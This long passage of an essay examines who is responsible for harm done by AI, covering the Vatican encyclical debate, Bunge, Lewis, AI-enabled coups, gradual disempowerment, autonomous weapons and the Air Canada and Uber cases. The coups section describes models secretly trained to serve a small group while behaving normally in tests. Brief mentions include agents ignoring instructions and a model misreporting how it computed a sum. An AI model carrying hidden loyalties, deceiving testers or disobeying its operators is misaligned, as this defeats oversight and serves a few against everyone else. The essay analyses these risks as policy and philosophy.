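The comparison with gardening supports the claim that makers are responsible for their systems better than the claim that they control them. A man who plants bamboo beside his neighbour's fence ought to pay when the roots come up on the other side, although he never directed them. If he knew that he didn't understand how bamboo spreads, he had more reason to be careful. Leo can therefore consistently say that makers are responsible for systems they don't fully understand, but it is harder for him to say that whatever those systems do expresses what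 the makers wanted.

Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its research into what happens inside models, spoke at the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican. Fortune (2026) describes him as a self-declared atheist. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (Olah, 2026), he agrees with the pope that models are mysterious even to the people who train them, but he is less sure than the pope about what they lack. He says his team keeps finding evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he doesn't know what this means.

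A functionalist would say that a state that mirrored fear closely enough was fear, while Leo would presumably still call it an imitation. Olah doesn't claim that models feel anything, so he and Leo don't flatly contradict each other. The evidence of introspection also has to be weighed against Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it had added two numbers.

Olah also said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for critics outside those pressures. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* took this as an argument that the companies can't be left to develop the most advanced AI alone. These pressures are also a reason to doubt that the makers of AI are fully in control. If a company would prefer to slow down but believes its competitors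 won't let it, the decision to continue is only partly its own.

### Bunge's argument without a soul

The Argentine philosopher Mario Bunge, a materialist who did not believe in souls, reached much the same view of computers as Leo. He first set it out in a two-part article, "Do Computers Think?" (1956). Budeguer (2025), in *¿Pueden pensar las computadoras?*, reconstructs his position from that article and later books. Bunge regards computers as artefacts that have no will of their own and that people use to reach their goals. He wrote that a computer amplifies thought without thinking, just as a microscope amplifies sight without seeing. In his view, when someone does a sum on a calculator, the person solves the problem and the calculator only applies its maker's rules.

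Bunge bases this on the theory that a mind is something a brain does, as digestion is something a stomach does. In this theory, thinking is also an emergent property, meaning that the whole system has it although its parts don't. For example, a person can play chess but none of the person's cells can. Bunge concludes that a mind can't be separated from its brain and run on something else, unlike a program, which can be moved from one computer to another.

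The conclusion doesn't follow from emergence alone, because a computer might also have properties that its chips lack. Bunge also needs the premise that only living systems of nerve cells can have this particular property. Budeguer reports that Gustavo Romero, one of Bunge's main followers, accepts most of Bunge's theory but leaves open whether a machine could have a mind. Romero points out that artificial hearts and kidneys already exist.

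Bunge also thought that computers could not solve inverse problems. In a direct problem, one knows the mechanism and calculates the result. In an inverse problem, one knows the result and must work out what produced it, and there may be many answers or none. Budeguer argues that solving inverse problems takes creativity, that no algorithm can do it, and that therefore no known computer can. One of his examples is finding an earthquake's epicentre from its effects.

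Seismologists' computers do this every day to locate earthquakes. The program guesses where the earthquake started and calculates when the shaking would have reached each recording station. It compares these times with the recorded ones, shifts the guess to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops shrinking. Each round involves solving a direct problem. Training a neural network works in a similar way.

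A defender of Bunge can say that the creative part was inventing the method. Budeguer adds that nobody knows of an algorithm that discovers new algorithms. But a few months before his article appeared, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to programs and an automatic test keeps the best ones. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 1969 method that is the standard comparison. People built the system and chose the test, so they deserve much of the credit, but none of them had thought of the new method.

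Budeguer doesn't report Bunge making the human-control claim, that domination by robots would really be domination by people. The closest statement is the headline quotation of an interview, TELOS's *Mario Bunge* (2009), in which he calls technology a tool and says that only politics can change society. He might well have accepted the claim, but his arguments don't establish it, because they are about whether a computer can think. A machine can do harm without thinking, as a bottle factory does if it ruins its owner.

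Bunge argued that nobody would want a machine that reproduced every function of the human mind. Budeguer finds this argument weak because the question is whether such a machine is possible. It is also weak because people who compete often produce things that none of them wanted.

### Lewis on power over nature

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and novelist, made a more general version of the human-control claim in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

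His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. People who own aeroplanes or radio stations can refuse to let others use them, and those others may become targets of bombs or propaganda. He thought contraception gives the living power over people who aren't yet born, since the living decide whether those people will exist. He concluded that each generation limits the power of later ones. If one generation learned to shape its descendants as it pleased, a few hundred planners might rule billions of people who came after them.

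Lewis's point is a useful correction to talk of what "humanity" can do with AI, because a few companies own the most capable models and decide who may use them. But it isn't true of all technology. Vaccination rid the world of smallpox by 1980, so nobody now depends on a vaccine's owner for protection from it. Lewis could answer that two governments still keep samples of the virus. That gives them some power, but it doesn't make eradicating smallpox a form of domination.

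Lewis's conclusion also fits poorly with the human-control claim. He thought the planners would have to give up traditional morality to decide what people should value. They would then be guided only by their own impulses, which come from heredity, digestion and chance. So just when a few people seemed to have complete control, nature would be controlling them. One can doubt this, because people who reject traditional morality may still have reasons for what they do. But Lewis saw that even people with enormous power over others may not be controlling events.

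### How a small group could seize power

Lewis's planners become more believable if they don't need anyone's help, which is the central idea of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed many others, such as soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

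A plot that needs more helpers is more likely to fail. Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or exposing the plot, and one such person is enough to stop it. With 1,000 helpers, the plot's chance of surviving is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, while with ten helpers it is about 90 per cent. The first figure is far too low for real plots, because people watch what others do before deciding, and many coups have survived some refusals. But replacing most of the helpers with obedient machines would still remove a protection.

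Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could get AI systems to play this part. In the first, a head of state openly orders military systems that obey only him, perhaps arguing that a single chain of command is safer. In the second, a few people at an AI company secretly train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If that model helps develop later ones, it can pass on the loyalty, and governments may buy those later models for their armies and ministries. In the third, a few people have sole access to systems far more capable than anyone else's, and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or influence the public.

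All three routes fit step 4 well, because the machines would be carrying out human aims whether or not they understood those aims. Davidson and colleagues propose that developers and governments search models for hidden loyalties, prevent any small group from having sole access to the most capable systems, and train AI systems to refuse to help with coups.

One objection is that the plan requires machines good enough to replace soldiers and officials across a whole country. No coup of this kind has happened, so the case rests on forecasts. Another objection is that the plotters' opponents would have AI too. This is reassuring only if the opponents' systems are about as good, and they might not be if the plotters have sole access to the most advanced AI.

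The plotters would also have to control their machines. Agents that ignore their instructions, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would make an unreliable army. This might discourage a cautious plotter, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a plotter who wrongly believed the army was obedient.

A successful plot could also outlast its planners. Suppose a dictator's machines keep order according to his instructions, accept no others, and continue after he dies. People would still be living under rules that a person had made, which is close to Lewis's idea of one generation ruling another. But no living person would be in control or able to change the rules.

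### How people could lose influence without a plot

In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, Fjelland retells Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which factory robots revolt. One of their leaders says, "To become like humans, it is necessary to kill and to dominate." Those robots clearly have a will. But humanity was already dying out before the revolt, because people had stopped having children in a world where robots did all the work.

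Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe something like this quieter disaster, without the revolt or the childlessness, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose most of their influence over society even if no group seized power and no AI system turned against its users. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
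2. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at more and more of this work.
3. Firms and governments that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
4. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to give them what they want.
5. Each institution's change pushes the others in the same direction, and people lose the means to reverse it.

The third step works even if everyone dislikes the result. Suppose two courier firms in a town each make $10 million a year while both employ human dispatchers. If one replaces its dispatchers with AI agents, it takes customers from the other and makes $14 million, while the other makes $4 million. If both do so, neither gains customers and each makes only $8 million, because the dispatchers used to buy many of the lunches the firms deliver. Whatever the other firm does, each makes more by replacing its dispatchers ($14 million instead of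 $10 million, or $8 million instead of $4 million). So both replace them and make less than they did before.

Taxes are an example of the fourth step. In rich countries, personal income taxes and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, so a government has a financial reason to keep its citizens educated and employed. If most revenue came from companies that ran on AI, that reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, which can often ignore their citizens. The companies could also use their money to influence elections, and people might get most of their news and advice from AI systems those companies owned.

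People have feared permanent unemployment from machines before, but those who lost one kind of work mostly found another. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that this time AI might do the new work too. Whether it can depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes, which nobody knows.

People also have influence for reasons other than their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway has great oil wealth and remains a democracy. These are good reasons to think that strong institutions can preserve that influence. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live in countries that still need everybody else's work, so neither case is quite like a society that needs hardly anyone's work.

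The shareholders of the AI companies could well be in charge, at least for a time, and that would fit the human-control claim, since some people would still be ruling over others. But the shareholders would face the same competition as the courier firms. If AI systems made better business decisions than they did, owners who insisted on deciding for themselves would lose money to owners who let the AI decide. Shareholders might keep their wealth and legal rights but have little idea what their companies were doing, or why.

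People would cause the whole process, since they would make each decision to buy an AI system or dismiss a worker. But nobody would have ordered the outcome, and people could have prevented it only by acting together, for example by agreeing on limits or taxes early enough. They may deserve some blame for failing to do so, but that failure is very different from using the machines to dominate one another. Leo's request to define responsibility at every stage would help less here than with a faulty product, because every firm might do its own part lawfully and reasonably.

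### Why misuse doesn't rule out loss of control

The predictions that people will misuse machines and that people may lose control of them can both be true. The human-control claim covers *any* harm or domination by machines, so no number of examples of misuse can prove it. A single case in which machines did harm that nobody intended and nobody could stop would refute it as a claim about control.

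The same event can also involve both. A group might use AI to take over a government and then find that its systems no longer follow orders. Fear of such a group could produce the same result if two rival countries each gave AI systems more authority than it thought wise because it expected the other to do so first.

The distinction matters in practice because a measure against one danger can increase the other. If a government puts all the most capable systems in one closely guarded place, it may be easier to notice when they misbehave, but whoever runs that place has the sole access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. If many companies and countries have such systems, a coup is harder, but so is getting everyone to switch the systems off.

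## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

When a whole economy gradually stops needing people, nobody in particular may be to blame. Some philosophers argue that a weapon that chooses its own targets could also kill people wrongfully and leave nobody who deserves the blame, although somebody built the weapon and somebody sent it. If they are right, step 5 is false of moral responsibility, even if a court can still make somebody pay.

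According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. Its operator may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where. Such a weapon doesn't have to use AI. A drone whose remote pilot picks every target is not autonomous in this sense, however advanced it is.

### Control and foresight

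The dispute is about two of Porter and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, that a person could have chosen otherwise (control) and could reasonably have foreseen the result (foresight). Suppose a driver's brakes fail without warning a week after a mechanic checked them, and the car hits a cyclist. The driver could neither stop the car nor expect the failure, so we don't blame him, although he was driving. If he had ignored a warning light for a month, we would blame him, because he had control and foresight earlier, when he decided to keep using the car.

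In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody who meets both conditions. With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operating manual divides the responsibility. It describes how the machine will behave, so an operator who follows it is in control and is responsible for the result. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down their house with one is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

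Matthias thinks this division breaks down when a machine keeps learning while people use it. His example is an office tower whose elevators adjust to the traffic by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The building's staff gave no command that caused the delay. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted it, because the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

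He adds in a note that it doesn't matter whether these machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns the people involved. So someone who believes that machines don't think can still accept his whole argument.

### A war crime with nobody to put on trial

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. There is no malfunction or targeting error. The AI knows the situation and has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the attack will frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

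Sparrow thinks that an army can fight justly only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he says, it treats its enemies like vermin. He also thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened. He accepts that accidents in war sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objects to using a weapon that typically has this result.

It would be fair to blame the programmers if they were negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a weapon that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

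Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the autonomous weapons of his time, which he considers still much like other long-range weapons. But he finds the comparison misleading for a weapon that really chooses its targets. If autonomy were only unpredictability, more autonomy would make a weapon less reliable, but armies want more autonomous weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. The officer's orders influence the weapon's choice but don't determine it. He argues that, at some point, blaming the officer means blaming them for a decision that someone or something else made.

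That leaves the weapon itself to hold responsible. An army could lock it up, damage it or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that none of this would be punishment unless the weapon suffered. Its suffering would have to matter enough to us that we would feel we had seriously wronged the weapon if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a person, and sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives. Sparrow doesn't believe that machines will ever meet this condition for punishment.

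| Party | Controlled the decision to bomb? | Foresaw it? | Can deserve punishment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | No | Only that the weapon might choose wrongly | Yes |
| Commanding officer | No, only the decision to send the weapon | Only that the weapon might choose wrongly | Yes |
| Weapon | Yes, in Sparrow's story | Yes, in Sparrow's story | No |

No row in the table meets every condition. Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who can make decisions that no adult controls but doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment for them. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill, if nobody is held responsible for their deaths, or to the officer held responsible for the weapon's decision.

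The responsibility gap is a problem for anyone who tries to infer the human-control claim from the no-thought claim. Even if the weapon can't deserve blame because it doesn't think, that doesn't give the programmers or the officer any more control or foresight. The weapon's lack of thought helps create the gap, because a weapon that was a full moral agent could take the blame itself.

A defender can borrow a distinction from Sparrow, who says that things with little or no autonomy play only a causal part in an outcome, and that if anyone is responsible, it is whoever put them in that position. If the defender believes that no machine has aims of its own, every weapon belongs in this group, alongside the artillery shell. This is a good answer to Sparrow, whose weapon has reasons for what it does. It is weaker against Matthias, whose elevator can do things that nobody could predict without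 having reasons. Even when a weapon clearly has no mind, the harm it does may be nobody's fault, as when a freak gust carries a shell into a school.

### Blaming people for taking the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a gap depends on the claim that the officer lacks control, and that this claim is false. An officer who decides whether to send the weapon, and where, can affect whether prisoners die even if the weapon makes the last decision. Similarly, the driver who ignored the warning light couldn't stop the car when the brakes failed, but he could have left it at home.

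The officer may also be able to foresee more than Sparrow's story suggests. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking surrendering soldiers on each mission. An officer who sends it once can reasonably expect that it won't. But over 1,000 missions the chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so whoever approves the whole campaign should expect one. Matthias dismisses such statistics because knowing that 97 per cent of elevators run well doesn't guarantee that a particular one will. That is true, but we blame a drunk driver for hitting a pedestrian even though he couldn't have predicted which one he would hit.

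The drunk driver deserves blame for taking an unreasonable risk. But the officer's risk would be reasonable if tests had shown that human pilots attack surrendering soldiers more often than the weapon does. It would then be hard to say what he did wrong by choosing the safer option, yet the weapon would still have killed the prisoners for reasons that would have made a human pilot a war criminal. Himmelreich's reply closes the responsibility gap when somebody was careless, but this case is much harder.

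Kevin Schieman is more optimistic, arguing in *The Soldier's Share* that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame for any wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon. One could support this by noting that officers already command soldiers whose decisions they can't fully predict. But a soldier who murders a prisoner against orders can be blamed for it, unlike an autonomous weapon.

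In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. The practice includes blaming people, but also asking for explanations and making sure the same thing doesn't happen again. The army could investigate the bombing, and engineers could retrain or scrap the weapon, which would be worth doing whether or not anyone deserved blame. But the prisoners' relatives could fairly object that preventing another bombing doesn't make anyone answerable for this one.

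### More than one gap

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" covers several things. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, which would look like this in Sparrow's case:

- The culpability gap is the one that Matthias described. The prisoners are dead and nobody deserves blame.
- In the moral accountability gap, the officer and the engineers can't explain why the bombing happened, even to one another, because they don't understand the weapon well enough.
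- In the public accountability gap, citizens and their representatives can't get an explanation from the government.
- In the active responsibility gap, people who design and use the weapon don't know enough, or care enough, about their duty to prevent such harm in the first place.

These gaps need different remedies. A record of what the weapon detected and how it ranked its options would help the engineers explain the bombing, but citizens would learn nothing from it if the army kept it secret. An independent inquiry could publish the record and still find that nobody was at fault. Training officers in what the weapon can't do might prevent the bombing. It would also narrow the culpability gap, because it would be fairer to blame an officer who ignored the training.

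An organisation might also deserve blame even if none of its members does. Christian List and Philip Pettit have shown how a group can reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three officers are allowed to use a weapon only if it is reliable and the area is clear of civilians.

| Officer | Is the weapon reliable? | Is the area clear? | Should we use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
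| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officers vote separately on reliability and civilians, a majority favors the weapon on each question and the group uses it, although two of the three think it shouldn't. If civilians die, it seems unfair to put all the blame on B, who was right about the civilians, or on C, who would have kept the weapon on the ground. But the army can be at fault for deciding this way. OpenAI likewise accepted some blame as an organization for the Hugging Face break-in, without naming any person at fault.

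In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares organisations with AI systems because both pursue goals without being human beings. The comparison supports step 5 to some extent, since an army or a company consists of people. But it also raises a problem for the defender, because if an organisation can be responsible without having experiences of its own, a machine's lack of experiences isn't enough to show that the machine can't be responsible. The defender could reply that an organisation's members can understand a moral criticism and change how the organisation works, whereas today's machines have no members who could do this.

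John Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks the hardest problem is punishment. When someone suffers a serious wrong, many people want the wrongdoer to suffer for it. If a robot did the harm and no person was at fault, nobody deserves that punishment. A law can make the manufacturer compensate the victims, but compensation without fault isn't the punishment people want. Danaher worries that they will look for a scapegoat, though he also sees a chance to rely less on retribution. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the related complaint about military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Someone who thinks punishment should only prevent harm has less reason to worry about this objection, since engineers can change the robot without making it suffer.

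### AI agents and the word "autonomous"

Writers on AI agents have taken up the same dispute. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people increase as users give an agent more control. Their argument is about safety, but it also applies to blame. A user who approves every command has some control over each one, while a user who only sets a goal may not learn what the agent did until it has finished.

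In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) blame some of the confusion on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at every step, while philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral principles and act on them, which no current AI system can do. If a company explains a deleted database by saying that its agent acted autonomously, people may stop asking who gave the agent permission to delete things.

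This is a good defence of the human-control side because it directs attention to decisions that people made. But Medsker and Virmani also describe conditions in which those decisions may not be enough to assign blame. Many people contribute to what an agent does and none of them controls all of it, the agent acts faster than anyone can step in, and existing legal and ethical rules assume that a human made each decision. If no one person fully controlled the outcome, finding out who gave permission doesn't prove that this person deserves all the blame.

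### Whom people blame

Whom people blame is a separate question from who deserves blame. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 40 students played a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which wrongly told them they had not done well enough to win $20. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot at least somewhat morally accountable. On average, the students held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than they would a vending machine. Many people are therefore willing to blame a machine over a small loss, though a game with a talking robot may encourage them to treat it as a person.

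*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* describes two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 participants. The participants blamed an AI about as much as a human who had done the same task, but they gave the human more responsibility for making sure that future decisions went well. When an AI does the task, somebody else would therefore have to take on that responsibility.

When a person and a machine share a task, the person may get more of the blame. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and an automated system shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. If only one of them had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both had made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human.

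Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart (2021) tested whether people blame humans less when they see a mind in a machine. They gave 347 participants a story about an AI system that risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser, and varied how sophisticated the system was. The more sophisticated it was, the more willing participants were to say it knew about the risk, and the more they blamed it. The results also suggested that participants shifted some of this blame from the person using the system. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo likewise found that people who see more of a human mind in an AI blame it more, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat.

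These studies give defenders of the no-thought claim a practical argument. If people who see a mind in a machine are more willing to excuse its users, reminding them that it may have no mind could keep companies and commanders under scrutiny. This would be useful even if the philosophical claim were uncertain. But most of the evidence comes from short fictional scenarios, and jurors who spend weeks hearing about a real death may judge differently.

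### What meaningful human control requires

Campaigners and many governments want to prevent the gap by requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control. The weapon must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, for example by stopping an attack when the enemy surrenders. At least one person involved in its design or use must also understand what the weapon can do and accept moral responsibility for it.

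Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, and such approval wouldn't always be enough. An officer who gets two seconds to confirm each target a computer suggests may press the button without judging the target. Sparrow made a similar point about pilots who rely on a computer to tell friends from enemies. He also predicted that armies would face pressure to drop human approval altogether, because an enemy can jam the radio link and a weapon that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't.

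The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's group of government experts, defined the weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the group's chair said that a system with this ability counts, whatever its designers built it for. The chair added that the definition covers a weapon that chooses which targets to attack when officers have named only a category, such as tanks, whereas a particular enemy formation picked out by officers is a specific group of targets.

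The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the July 2026 draft, which would have banned the use of these weapons where users couldn't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the laws of war require. The draft also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Rules like these would narrow the gap mainly by keeping the least predictable weapons off the battlefield. They would also make it easier to blame an officer who used a weapon without knowing what it might do. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition argues that responsibility is possible only with meaningful control, which depends partly on users understanding how the weapon works.

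The Red Cross wanted two further rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would rule out an attack like the one in Sparrow's story. The other would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus is a military target only while it is carrying soldiers, and a weapon might strike after the bus has gone back to carrying civilians.

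The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria complained that a few countries had made major changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text still requires "control and human judgment", but countries read this differently. Russia wants each state to decide what form control should take. Turkey said that the words set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control over a weapon. The chair had earlier asked the group whether people can exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If they can, an officer who sets the area and the type of target and then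 lets the weapon select targets might satisfy the rule, although Sparrow would say the officer doesn't control the killings.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). On 21 November the members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026) reports that some countries had rejected the word "negotiation". The new mandate still allows the experts to recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

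The treaty works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Notizie.it reports that two European Union diplomats said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto.

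In the meantime, the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and they place duties on states and individuals, not on machines. In 2019 the treaty's members also endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. An army therefore can't blame the aircraft for the dead prisoners, but neither the laws nor the principle settles how a court should treat an officer who tested the weapon carefully, followed every rule and had good reason to think it would spare the prisoners.

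## Air Canada's chatbot, the Uber crash and the law on AI harm

In two cases outside war, officials had to decide who was responsible for a machine's mistake, but not whether the machine could think. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a chatbot error that cost a customer a few hundred dollars, and prosecutors in Arizona handled the case of a test car that killed a pedestrian.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

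Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, a discount for people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot wrongly answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to another page of the website, which said that Air Canada did not give the discount after a trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the discount on 17 November. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt and the airline couldn't agree on a refund.

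In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. In his view, the chatbot was simply part of the website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website.

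The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, not the airline's wording. As he reports it, the argument would also have applied to a human employee who gave the same wrong answer over the telephone. It would have been a bad argument even if the chatbot had understood every word it produced, so Rivers had no reason to ask whether it did.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct information was one click away. Rivers answered that customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another, or to check one against the other.

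He ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages should apparently have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two $10 errors. It gives the total price of the two tickets as $1,630.36, but they cost $794.98 and $845.38, which makes $1,640.36. It also overstates the discounted price of the outward flight by $10.

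The decision is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it doesn't come from a court, and the lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on a contract it didn't submit, and it didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care, but he didn't say what reasonable care would have been. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a case like this, and the customer would then bear the loss.

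### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The system was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Most of the following sequence comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

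| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The system changed its classification several times and never predicted her path correctly |
| 1.2 | The system recognised that a collision was imminent, but did not brake hard |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up at the road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer left |
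| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph |

Smart Cities Dive reports the 1.2-second mark. Fortune (2019) reports the first classification and quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the label changed, the system stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

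The car was travelling at about 45 mph, or 20 metres a second, so it was more than 100 metres away when it first detected her. A car braking hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about 30 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away, too close to stop, but immediate hard braking would have reduced the speed at impact to roughly 17 mph. Uber's engineers had programmed the system to wait for a second at this point because they worried about false alarms. They had also programmed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash, and were relying on the operator to brake instead.

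Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. According to the NTSB, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been watching the road. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The NTSB found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators poorly, and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving and cut the operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB also mentioned weak oversight by Arizona's transport department and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. After the crash, Uber told investigators that its new software would have started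 braking more than four seconds before the impact.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause doesn't assign blame or liability, and federal law prevents anyone from using its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The NTSB published its findings about the company's safety culture eight months later. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death.

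### The moral crumple zone

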